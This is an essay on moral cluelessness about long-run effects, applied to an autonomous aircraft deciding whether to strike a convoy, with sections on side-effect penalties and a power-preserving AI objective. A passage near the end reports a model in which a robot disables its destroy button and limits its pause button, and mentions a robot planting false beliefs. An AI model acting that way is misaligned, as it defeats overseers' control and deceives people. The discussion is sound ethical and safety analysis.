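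Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, argues that the effects of an act do not die away, because small acts change who is later born. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, illustrates this with the example of helping an old lady across the road. The helper gets home slightly later and delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others in turn. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child and her descendants do then depends partly on the decision to help.

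If an air strike on the convoy closes the road, thousands of people will get home at different times, and within a year different children will be born. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) note that an American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime and that about 3 in every 1,000 accidents kill someone, so roughly one motorist in 100 will be in a fatal accident. Some of the children will be in such accidents, and some will prevent deaths.

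According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), the foreseeable consequences of many acts are only "a drop in the ocean". Mogensen (2019) retells an extreme case in *Maximal cluelessness*. Johann Kühberger, a music director at the cathedral in Passau, reportedly said that as a boy he had saved another boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the other boy was Adolf Hitler.

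### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

It is tempting to reply that good and bad surprises will cancel. Greaves points out that they cancel only in part. Suppose each later effect of a strike either causes one death or prevents one, with equal chances and independently of the rest. After $n$ effects, the average size of the net difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}},$$

which is 80 deaths for 10,000 effects and 800 for a million. If no pump is involved, the strike on the convoy saves two lives on the first day. With 10,000 later effects of this kind, it would still cost lives overall about 49% of the time.

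So nobody can know which act will turn out better, but the strike's expected gain is still two lives. Each later effect is as likely to prevent a death as to cause one, so it adds zero to the expected total. Greaves thinks this is the right answer for effects like those of helping the old lady. For any story in which helping her leads to the birth of a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. An agent should give both stories the same probability, so the comparison depends only on the foreseeable effects.

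"Foreseeable" here covers any effect that the evidence makes more likely under one choice than under the other, even if it is unlikely under both. A 1% chance of breaking the pump therefore counts.

The step to equal probabilities relies on a principle of indifference, under which an agent treats possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and applying it without restriction does lead to contradictions. Suppose we know only that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. The chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours.

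Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Researchers who interpret medical trials rely on a similar principle when they start by treating the possible results as equally likely, and few people would stop trusting trials because of a puzzle about books. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but equal probabilities seem clearly right when every story has an exact counterpart with the two acts swapped.

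### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the cases with matching stories simple. In a complex case, there are specific reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be better, specific reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the reasons against each other. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity whose bed nets save children's lives and so change the size of the later population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would do harm and that it would do good, but the arguments aren't symmetrical, so being unsure is no reason to give each side a probability of one half.

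Greaves also lists a government's decision whether to go to war as a complex case, and many individual strikes are probably complex cases too. Stopping the convoy might discourage an offensive and shorten the war, but it might also lead survivors to join the enemy, as bombing seems to have done in Vietnam.

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, think exact symmetry is rare even in everyday life. For example, someone who gets up early will probably get more work done, and there is some reason to think that work could affect the future. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* goes further, arguing that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

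Greaves is unsure how much complex cluelessness should worry anyone. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to give up caffeine has the same structure as the choice about bed nets, yet most people make such choices without much distress.

### When the evidence fits many probabilities

One way to represent this uncertainty is to give the agent a set of all the probabilities that are reasonable given the evidence. The agent then needs a rule for choosing how to act. Mogensen defends the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

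In the convoy case, suppose the strike might shorten the war and prevent 1,000 deaths, or prolong it and cause 1,000. Let $x$ be the chance that it shortens the war minus the chance that it prolongs it. Compared with waiting, the expected number of lives saved is

$$2 + 1000x.$$

If the evidence fits any $x$ from −0.01 to 0.01, this number ranges from −8 to 12, and the maximality rule permits the aircraft to fire or to wait. The rule would require it to fire only if the designers could exclude every value of $x$ at or below −0.002, and to do that they would have to know the difference between two tiny probabilities to within a fifth of a percentage point.

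Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and to Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. He concludes that an impartial donor need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, even though an average wish costs about $7,500 and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put the cost of saving a young child's life with bed nets at about $4,500. Either donation could slightly change the chance of human extinction, and so many people may live in the future that even a minute change could matter more than the child's life. Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set of reasonable probabilities is wide enough to support his conclusion, since there is no accepted theory of how wide it should be.

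A weapon that followed the maximality rule would be alarming. Thorstad and Mogensen object that a closely related rule permits a clueless person to spend the day poisoning pigeons instead of going to work, and the maximality rule permits everything the related rule permits. It could therefore permit a targeting program to strike almost anything if there was some chance that the strike would end the war sooner.

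The maximality rule can also permit a series of choices that is certain to do worse than another. Mogensen cites an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if any probability from 10% to 90% is reasonable for the claim, each bet has a negative expected value at some of those probabilities, so the rule permits the agent to refuse both.

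A more cautious rule avoids this by choosing the act whose lowest expected value is highest. An agent that follows this rule and looks ahead will take both bets. Mogensen thinks the rule is too pessimistic, because it makes the agent behave as if the worst estimate of each act were correct. The rule can also require the agent to pay to avoid free information.

Other critics object that the maximality rule is too abrupt. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities, so a slight, arbitrary change in where someone draws it can turn complete indeterminacy into a firm preference. If the lowest reasonable value of $x$ is −0.0021, the aircraft may wait, but if it is −0.0019, the aircraft must fire. This objection seems right, but it applies to the rule more than to the uncertainty behind it. *Should you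 go with your best guess?* argues that indeterminate beliefs are often rational. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches an account of cluelessness without sets of probabilities, so giving up the sets may not remove the problem.

Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that it can be rational to move arbitrarily from an imprecise belief to a precise one. That might be enough for a private bet, but in the convoy case the designer's arbitrary choice of number determines who dies, because the aircraft fires if the designer picks $x = 0$ and waits if the designer picks $x = -0.005$.

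### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that cluelessness is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it. They imagine a sealed box of two enchanted dice that gives $1 to anyone who shakes it. A below-average total saves someone's life, and any other total kills someone. On the usual view that killing is worse than failing to save, nobody should shake the box. But driving to the supermarket is much the same, with groceries in place of the dollar, because over the centuries the drive will cause many deaths and prevent many others.

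The full argument has these premises:

1. Almost any act indirectly causes many harms and many benefits that the agent cannot predict.
2. The agent has no more reason to expect a particular harm or benefit of this kind from acting than from staying still.
3. The reasons against causing a harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal one.
4. The reasons against causing a harm are also stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
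5. The reasons for providing a benefit are not much stronger, if at all, than the reasons for letting someone receive it.
6. The unpredictable effects matter more in total than the foreseeable ones.

It follows that an agent should try to cause as few consequences as possible and merely allow the rest. In practice, this seems to mean doing as little as she can.

The fourth premise comes from a case by Philippa Foot, in which a driver can reach five drowning people in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think she must not do it, even though she would be actively saving the five. The fifth premise is needed because acting also produces benefits, and extra credit for these could offset the extra blame for the harms. MacAskill and Mogensen reject such credit with a case in which you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person or let somebody else use it to save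 five. If saving people yourself earned enough extra credit, you should use the drug to save the one person, which is clearly wrong.

Let $k$ again be the weight of a caused death relative to one that the agent fails to prevent. Suppose the strike's unpredictable effects cause $n$ deaths and prevent $n$ others in expectation. Compared with staying still, its score in lives is

$$(3 - k) - (k-1)n.$$

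The first part is the foreseeable gain from saving 3 people and killing 1. With $k = 1.5$, the score is negative once $n$ exceeds 3. With $k = 1.1$, it is negative once $n$ exceeds 19. Over several centuries $n$ would surely exceed 19, so even a slight preference for allowing deaths over causing them would keep the aircraft on the ground.

A machine that only minimises deaths has $k = 1$, so the term with $n$ disappears. Arkin's governor also avoids the problem, because it prohibits particular kinds of attack, not all actions that cause deaths. The risk is greatest for a machine whose designers give extra weight to the deaths it causes and also give it a long horizon.

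### Which deaths is an agent responsible for?

MacAskill and Mogensen treat the conclusion that people should sit still for life as absurd, and ask which assumption to reject. Most of the possible solutions limit which deaths an agent is responsible for.

Lenman would limit responsibility to effects that an ideally conscientious person could foresee, but "foresee" is hard to define. If it requires knowing that an effect will happen, the limit permits reckless endangerment. A fixed probability threshold creates a different problem. Suppose an agent can press a button that brings a modest benefit but has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. If she then learns that it would kill a million people, with the same probability, she obviously has to reconsider, but the threshold still excludes the risk. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that the cutoff must depend on how bad the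 outcome would be, and their own method of weighting outcomes by probability already allows for this.

Someone could instead count a harm only when the evidence suggests that acting makes it more likely. This would include the deaths from the pump and exclude the effects of delayed traffic. But Greaves's reason for ignoring the traffic does not work here, because equal chances of causing and preventing a death cancel only if the two have equal weight, and people who accept the third and fourth premises deny that. They would have to say that the duty not to cause harm is a duty not to raise anyone's risk.

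That idea leads to a second way out, which is to ask whether the act is unfair to any particular person. As far as anyone can tell, a drive to the supermarket is as likely to help each person, living or future, as to harm them. Nobody can complain of a higher risk, and the driver benefits. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case adapted from Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to the deaths of a greater number of patients. The ambulance might improve everyone's prospects, since each resident is more likely to be a patient than the pedestrian, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to use it.

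The ambulance matters for autonomous weapons because Simpson and Müller also compare the risks that each civilian faces. They say that lower risk is necessary but not sufficient to justify a weapon, so they could agree that the town should not use the ambulance. Anyone who thinks lower risk is sufficient has to accept the ambulance too. But the case is weaker than it looks as a reply to the second way out. The ambulance's makers know in which situation it will kill a pedestrian and have built it to do so, while people driving to the supermarket have not planned a death and could not describe how one will happen. This may be a good reason to treat the cases differently.

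A third limit would exclude harm that results from other people's free choices. Most of the deaths that follow from a changed birth would then be the responsibility of whoever caused them directly. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator. The trader knows that the dictator will use the weapons to murder civilians, and will buy them elsewhere if the trader refuses. The trader should still refuse, even though someone else would do the killing. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that we might blame the trader but wouldn't blame everyone in a supply chain that made a murder possible, so the duty must depend on a narrower idea of causing harm.

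The button and the arms trader each refute one limit taken alone. Neither refutes a rule that excludes a harm only if it comes through other people's choices and the agent has no particular reason to expect it. The trader expects the murders, and the button kills without anyone else's help. This combined rule would remove much of what makes driving seem forbidden, though it needs a better justification than avoiding these examples. It would excuse little of the harm a weapon does, because broken water systems kill without anyone deciding that they should, and an army that has read the evidence from Vietnam has a reason to expect survivors to join the enemy.

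On the counterfactual account of harm, an act cannot make someone worse off if she would never have existed without it. This suggests a further limit on the harm a strike can do, since as more of the population owes its existence to the strike, fewer people can be its victims. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this limit takes too long to apply. People who exist because of the strike will harm others who would have existed anyway, and it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years for everyone affected to owe their existence to the strike.

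Even staying still may not count as merely allowing things to happen. If an earthquake throws a woman on top of a man and she suffocates him by not moving, she has surely done more than let him die. On Jonathan Bennett's theory, a person who sits motionless for life may also bring about the future that follows, since almost any other behaviour would have led to a different one. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the future as a whole might depend on that person's stillness even if no single death in it does. They aren't fully confident that their argument requires staying still, but they think anything it required instead would be nearly as bad.

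Their preferred solution is to aim directly at improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The possible long-run benefit then counts in favour of acting, so a small foreseeable gain no longer has to outweigh a huge unpredictable harm by itself. They accept that this is extremely demanding, because it permits little except work for future generations. It also seems easy to abuse in war, since almost any government can claim that its victory will make the future safer.

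### What is right and how to choose

Cluelessness about long-run effects is a weaker objection to "fewest deaths" as a criterion of what is right than as a procedure for deciding what to do. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a reply that shares its title with Lenman's article, argues that what fundamentally matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it. A death in 200 years is still bad even if nobody can predict it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares the problem to scepticism about the external world. If failing to refute the sceptic doesn't disprove the external world, not knowing the consequences shouldn't disprove that they determine what is right.

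Eugene Bales argued in 1971 that a theory can correctly state what makes acts right without giving anyone a usable method for identifying those acts. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could work out the best act every time. Because people lack the archangel's abilities, Hare argued, they should mostly follow simple principles and use slower, critical thinking to choose them.

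Peter Railton added in 1984 that someone may do more good by not constantly trying to. In his example, Juan spends money travelling to see his depressed wife, Linda, when the money might have done more good if given to charity. A man who calculated the best outcome every time might be a worse husband and do less good over his lifetime. Juan doesn't aim for the best outcome each time, but Railton required that he would change how he lives if he came to think it wasn't morally defensible.

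This defence of indirect methods works well when people know the method's results. The triage nurse can trust pulse and breathing because doctors have seen which patients live. Under cluelessness, the defence seems circular. The long-run effects of following a rule are as hard to know as those of a single act, so Hare's critical thinker would have no basis for ranking the rules.

Rule consequentialism, which *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) describes as the main alternative to judging each act separately, faces the same difficulty. It tells people to act on the set of rules that leads to the best overall outcome. In the paper's mathematical version, finding these rules closely resembles reinforcement learning. But a learning program needs feedback, and it never receives any from the far future.

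### Simple rules for clueless agents

Thorstad and Mogensen try to avoid this circularity by separating substantive rationality, which is about what act to choose, from procedural rationality, which is about how to decide. They argue that judgements about how to decide don't simply follow from judgements about what to choose. For example, an investor who buys the best available stock because mysterious voices told him to has made the right choice in an irrational way. So even when we have no idea which act is best, we may still be able to tell a good way of deciding from a bad one.

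They support this with three decisions:

| Decision | What they think a rational person would do |
|---|---|
| Give away $1 billion | Gather substantial evidence and build detailed models, including models of the long-term effects |
| Give away $500 | Leave it to a larger organisation if possible, or else use a sparse model and some evidence |
| Get up now or sleep in | Gather no evidence and choose quickly from the short-term effects |

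All three decisions might affect the far future, and these possible effects might account for most of each decision's expected value. Thorstad and Mogensen still think it is reasonable to ignore such effects when deciding whether to get up.

They reject several solutions that are more obvious. Gathering evidence before acting takes effort and is itself an act with unknown effects. Assigning precise probabilities would make the decision to get up depend on whether getting up has a $10^{-16}$ or a $10^{-14}$ chance of preventing a catastrophe, which nobody can judge. Treating very small probabilities as zero doesn't help, because people can't tell whether such chances fall above or below the cutoff.

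Their alternative is to use heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore some of the available information. A person who has heard of only one of two tennis players can predict the winner quite well by picking that one. Heuristics save effort, and sometimes they also give better answers. The reason is statistical:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

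Bias is a model's tendency to be wrong in one direction. Variance is how much its predictions change when someone fits it to different data. A complicated model can fit accidental patterns in old records, which raises its variance. For example, adding the driver's weight to a model of how long cars last would probably make its predictions worse.

Suppose a certain kind of strike leads to 4 later deaths on average. A simple rule that always predicts 3 has a bias of −1 and no variance, so its squared bias plus variance is 1. A detailed model that is right on average but typically off by 3 has a variance of 9, so the simple rule is much better. But if the true average is 10, the simple rule's bias is −7 and its total rises to 49. Designers can estimate the variance by refitting a model to different batches of old records, but to find the bias they need to know how many people actually died.

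*Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* raises a similar objection, that even if heuristics have worked well in local decisions, it is unclear why they should also work for effects on the scale of the long-term future. We know the tennis rule works because someone compared its predictions with results. Nobody can do the same for a rule about military strikes, because there is no record of how many deaths each strike had caused 300 years later.

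It is reasonable to decide quickly about getting up, with or without such a list, because deliberating takes time and effort and we have no way to do better. Karlan (2020) argues similarly that an ideal adviser would tell limited reasoners to use heuristics, because they make more mistakes when they attempt the complicated rules of an ideal reasoner. But a weapon's designers have less excuse for deciding quickly than someone lying in bed. Although the aircraft has only seconds to choose, they have years to design its rule, which may govern thousands of strikes. Their decision is closer to giving away $1 billion, so they should do the detailed work even if the rule the aircraft follows is very simple.

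*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes methods that could help organisations with such work. Organisations use them to identify alternative policies and examine those policies against many plausible futures, without trying to predict which future will happen. These methods also leave out information to make what matters most easier to see.

### What could justify a rule that nobody can check?

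We can't observe the long-run record of a targeting rule, so we need another way to justify it. The justification is strongest when the designers have looked for specific reasons to expect later effects and found none that favours either choice. Greaves's argument then applies, and the aircraft can decide by the foreseeable effects. The argument doesn't apply without that search, because a designer who never asked about water supplies knows of no reason to expect deaths from disease, but this ignorance of available evidence doesn't make the two choices symmetrical.

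Even when the search finds reasons on both sides, a rule can still be justified if it does better than the alternatives on every reasonable probability. Suppose the aircraft can destroy the convoy just as reliably before it reaches the pump, with the same deaths on the first day. Striking earlier is better whether the strike shortens or prolongs the war, because it avoids the deaths from dirty water and has about the same unknown effects on the war. A rule about where to strike is much easier to justify than one about whether to strike, because whether to strike depends on $x$.

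Some rules are justified whatever their long-run effects. If soldiers who surrender have a right not to be shot, attackers have a duty not to shoot them, and that duty justifies a rule against doing so. The paralysis argument counts against this justification only if the duty covers every death that an act might eventually cause. A duty that forbids a particular way of treating people doesn't extend that far, and a machine can follow it without forecasting anything beyond the shot.

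If none of these justifications is available, the designers can't honestly claim that their rule saves lives in the long run. They can say that it saves lives over the period for which they have evidence, and that they know of no better rule. Under Railton's condition, this claim remains reasonable only while someone keeps looking for later harm and can change the rule. An aircraft that never learns what happened at the pump can't meet that condition by itself.

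## Can a machine protect the long run without predicting it?

Nobody can forecast all the deaths that follow from a strike, so some researchers have looked for objectives that don't include those deaths. One idea is to keep options open. A town with a working water pump can cope with more futures than a town without one, including futures nobody foresaw. Programmers can implement this idea as a penalty for side effects or as an objective to preserve people's power to reach their own goals. Governments can also limit where, when and at what a weapon may fire. All these approaches need less forecasting than counting later deaths would, but none avoids it completely.

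### Penalties for side effects

Weld and Etzioni's program protected only the conditions that someone had listed. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, tried to do without the list by measuring which situations the machine can no longer bring about. Let $R(x,y)$ be how easily the machine can get from situation $x$ to situation $y$, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. If $s$ is the present situation, $b$ a baseline for comparison and $N$ the number of possible situations, the penalty is

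$$d(s,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b,y)-R(s,y)\}.$$

Smashing a vase adds a lot to the penalty, because the machine can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is intact. The machine can move a chair back after moving it, so that adds almost nothing.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the possible situations with $n$ extra goals. The machine doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most it could still achieve on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. Apart from a scaling factor, the score is

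$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\lambda$ the weight on side effects.

Suppose a robot bulldozer has to reach the far side of a village, and the shortest route runs over the water pump. Its two extra goals are "the pump is running" and "the bulldozer is back at the depot". The values are invented.

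| Action | Reward | Attainable on "pump" | Attainable on "depot" | Penalty | Score at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive over the pump | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Go around | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The bulldozer goes around. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it would drive over the pump, which then scores 0.92 against 0.89 for the detour.

In this example, someone had to think of the pump. But Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals also worked in small simulated worlds, presumably because breaking things tends to change what a machine can do in general. A follow-up from the same year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single random goal in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The machine completed its task and avoided many side effects.

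Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that both methods measure what the machine could still do, not what people could. If the bulldozer carries spare parts and can rebuild the pump in an hour, crushing the pump incurs very little penalty under either formula, even though the villagers have no spare parts and lose their water.

### How the baseline changes the behaviour

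The baseline matters here as much as the default did in the formula for harm. The table shows three possible baselines and the mistake each one makes more likely.

| Baseline | The machine compares the present with | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when someone switched it on | It tries to stop changes it had no part in |
| Inaction since the start | The world as it would be if the machine had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
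| Inaction from now on | The world as it will be if the machine does nothing further | It ignores harm that it has already set in motion |

If the baseline is the starting state, the machine is penalized whenever an option disappears, whoever removed it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a machine that has a reason to stop a customer from eating sushi off a conveyor belt. In a war, the same baseline would give a robot a reason to protect a pump from the enemy's shells, which resembles the inaction clause in Asimov's First Law. But it would also give the robot a reason to prevent ordinary changes, such as a farmer cutting down a tree.

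Comparing with inaction since the start removes that incentive but can give the robot a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the robot earns a reward for fixing a pump that is about to fail. Had it done nothing, the pump would have broken, so if the penalty covers gains as well as losses, the robot can collect its reward and then break the pump to reduce the penalty.

Turner and colleagues' formula restarts the comparison at every step, so once the robot has repaired the pump, the comparison world contains a working pump too. However, restarting the comparison also lets delayed harm escape the penalty. If the robot sets an explosive beside the pump with a one-hour timer, it could still defuse the charge, so the attainable value of "the pump is running" hardly falls. A minute later, the robot does nothing, so the formula compares doing nothing with doing nothing and gives a penalty of zero.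 The same happens every minute until the charge explodes. Krakovna and colleagues addressed delayed effects by simulating what happens if the machine stays passive after each option and comparing those futures. This works if the simulation runs for more than an hour and includes the timer, so the designer again has to choose a horizon and predict what happens within it.

### Preserving people's power

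Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Potham, an independent researcher, want the machine to protect people's options instead of its own. For each person $h$ and each goal $g$ that the person might have, it would estimate $C_h^g$, the discounted probability that the person reaches the goal, without trying to learn what anyone wants. This is 1 if the goal is already met, and each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor $\gamma_h$. The estimate uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and the social norms they follow.

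A person's power, measured in bits, is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} \left(C_h^g\right)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can reliably choose any of eight goals has 3 bits, and someone stuck with one outcome has 0. Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$, which squares each goal's probability of success and so gives more weight to reliability. Four goals that each have a 50% chance then add only as much to the sum as one certain goal.

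The total for everyone at one moment is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

Here $\xi$ controls how strongly the formula protects the weakest. At $\xi = 1$, taking away one person's last bit of power is never worthwhile for the sake of one other person who also has a single bit, however powerful that other person becomes. At $\xi = 2$, giving unlimited power to three such people would not be enough. The objective then combines future moments:

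$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma_r^{\,t}\, 2^{-\eta P_t}\right)^{\rho}\,\right].$$

The machine's own discount factor is $\gamma_r$. Raising $\eta$ makes a period of very low power harder to offset with a better period, and raising $\rho$ makes uncertain futures count for less.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these forms from axioms. One axiom requires that adding a goal nobody can reach changes nothing, and another requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves $P$ the same. They also require impatience, which means that power now counts for more than the same power later. Parfit's objection to discounting therefore applies to $\gamma_r$ too.

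### The power objective and the convoy

To apply the formula to the convoy, set $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ to 1. Each person then adds 1 divided by their own sum of squared chances. Someone with eight reliable goals adds 1/8. Suppose a dead person, left with only one outcome, adds 1. Each death therefore adds 7/8, and if nothing but the deaths changes anyone's power, the strike beats waiting over an endless future when

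$$1 + 4\gamma_r^{12} < 3.$$

This is exactly the condition for a machine that minimises discounted deaths, so the new objective has gained nothing yet.

The gain comes from counting losses to the people who survive. Suppose 1,000 people depend on the pump, and losing it cuts each person's sum from 8 to 7.5. Together these losses add $1000 \times (1/7.5 - 1/8) \approx 8.3$, the same as 9.5 deaths would add. They begin on the day of the strike, so even an aircraft that looks only one day ahead would hold its fire, without forecasting any disease. In this respect the power formula works like an early surrogate for later deaths.

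Whether it is a good surrogate depends on the list of goals. If the list contained 8,000 reliable goals instead of eight and the broken pump still removed half a goal from each person's sum, the loss to all 1,000 people would count as less than a hundred-thousandth of a death. Heitzig and Potham recognise this kind of distortion, which can arise when a list divides some goals into many more variations than others. As an alternative, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. That removes the need for a separate list, but someone still has to decide how finely the machine's model divides the world into states.

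The formula also needs a rule about the dead. It works in this example because the dead stay in the sum. If a programmer dropped them, each death would remove a term and raise the total, just as if the victim had become all-powerful. Heitzig and Potham expect problems about population ethics and who counts as human to arise in very large settings, but with a weapon they would arise the first time it was fired.

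The machine needs a model of how actions change the world, but it doesn't need information about what people want. Heitzig and Potham say that training the model is difficult, and their paper doesn't cover it. If the model doesn't connect a pump to anyone's drinking water, the objective won't protect the pump.

### What such a machine would do

Several of the predictions come from proofs about toy models. In one, a robot that offers choices to an error-prone person stops adding options when more would cause too many mistakes. In another, a person wants A or B, and each order or confirmation has a 10% chance of being a mistake. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, asking for one confirmation raises the person's chance-adjusted power to get the right result from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it very slightly by causing more delays and mistaken cancellations, so the robot asks only once.

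For a weapon, asking that question would cut the chance that a mistaken attack order goes through from 10% to about 1%, but the convoy might be gone by the time the officer answers.

In a third model, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, since destroying the robot would permanently remove the help it gives people. In one simulation, it left the pause button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step was below about 1 in 11. Disabling the destroy button may be tolerable in a household assistant, but few commanders would accept it in a weapon.

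Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow social norms, share resources fairly and be reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, though they present these as hypotheses without formal analysis. They list less attractive possibilities too, such as the robot giving people false beliefs about one another when this would help them coordinate.

The robot would also choose partly at random. The odds of one action against another are $2^{\beta_r \Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in long-run power and $\beta_r$ sets how strictly the robot maximises. Heitzig and Potham want some randomness because the model or the measure may be wrong, and strict maximisation could exploit the errors. But if firing is 1 bit worse than waiting and $\beta_r = 5$, the robot still fires in 1 case out of 33. This is more serious for a weapon than for an assistant, which can usually apologise for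 a bad choice. A weapon that faced 100 such decisions would wrongly fire about three times.

The designers could make the robot plan on the assumption that it may stop working. With a 1% chance of failure each month, a robot that ran a town's pumps would have to allow for an 11% chance of failing within a year. It would then have a reason to train local engineers instead of making the town depend on it. In a more pessimistic version, the robot would plan for the possibility that it could become corrupted and start minimising people's power. Heitzig and Potham only sketch these ideas, and they plan to test their approach in later work.

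### Should autonomous robots be pacifists?

All these measures have trouble with killing, because it can't be reversed. Suppose situations differ only in which people are alive, and a weapon can kill anyone but revive no one. Under relative reachability, the first death puts half of all situations out of reach, and the second puts another quarter out of reach. After ten deaths, an eleventh removes less than 0.05% of all situations. The penalty would therefore restrain the weapon less with each person it killed.

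The baseline then determines whether the weapon fires. If the baseline is inaction, waiting for the convoy to pass carries no penalty, so the three people the convoy kills don't add to it. With a large enough $\lambda$, the aircraft never fires. If the baseline is the starting state, three deaths put 87.5% of situations out of reach and one death puts 50%, so a machine that looks one day ahead fires.

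In *Should Autonomous Robots Be Pacifists?* (2013), the philosopher Ryan Tonkens defends the first result on principle. He thinks most of the debate concentrates on whether robots could obey the laws of war and whether they would make war more humane. He asks instead what values people should give a robot if they can choose them, and answers that they should not program it to kill people intentionally or to take part in war. One of his reasons is that people ought to be pacifists themselves, and that building a machine to kill violates that duty.

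Anyone who thinks some wars are justified will reject that premise. They can also point out that refusing to fight leads to deaths. In the convoy case, if the chance $p$ that the strike breaks the pump is 0.3, refusing leads to 0.8 more deaths on average than striking. If only the aircraft can stop the convoy, a promise never to kill does not protect the three people in the convoy's path.

Tonkens's conclusion has some support even without his premise. A soldier may have to shoot to stay alive, but a robot has no life to defend, so only the defence of others could justify its killing. A pacifist robot could still clear mines, carry the wounded or shoot down an unmanned missile. The rule is also easy to apply when the long-run effects are unknown. It forbids intentional killing, not every act that eventually contributes to a death, so the paralysis argument doesn't apply to it. At $p = 0.9$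 the rule also saves lives, but only by luck, because it ignores $p$ and gives the same answer at $p = 0.1$.

### Limits set from outside the machine

Most governments want robots that can fight, but within limits. The ICRC has proposed such limits since 2021. Its proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict the targets of all other autonomous weapons, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which armies could use them. A human would have to be able to supervise and deactivate them. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) stresses that the aim is not to ban all such weapons.

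ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the legal argument that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because only people can judge whether an attack is lawful and activation is their last chance to do so. On this view, the commander must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it could happen, along with any foreseeable indirect harm.

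Without limits, that task is enormous. If there are ten enemy vehicles and the weapon can make one strike, the commander has ten results to assess. If it can make up to three strikes, there are 175 combinations of destroyed vehicles, and if it can hit all ten, there are 1,023. Allowing for different times of day multiplies the number again.

The limit on target types also reduces misidentification, because a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed may look the same as one full of fleeing civilians. People are even harder to classify, since a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may produce nearly the same sensor readings. Even a white flag is ambiguous. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

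Armies already observe many of these limits. They mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under supervision. Mines are the main exception. The definition leaves a large gap, because a weapon that only locks on to a target chosen by a person doesn't count as autonomous. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. The ICRC's limits would not cover these drones if a person picked the target.

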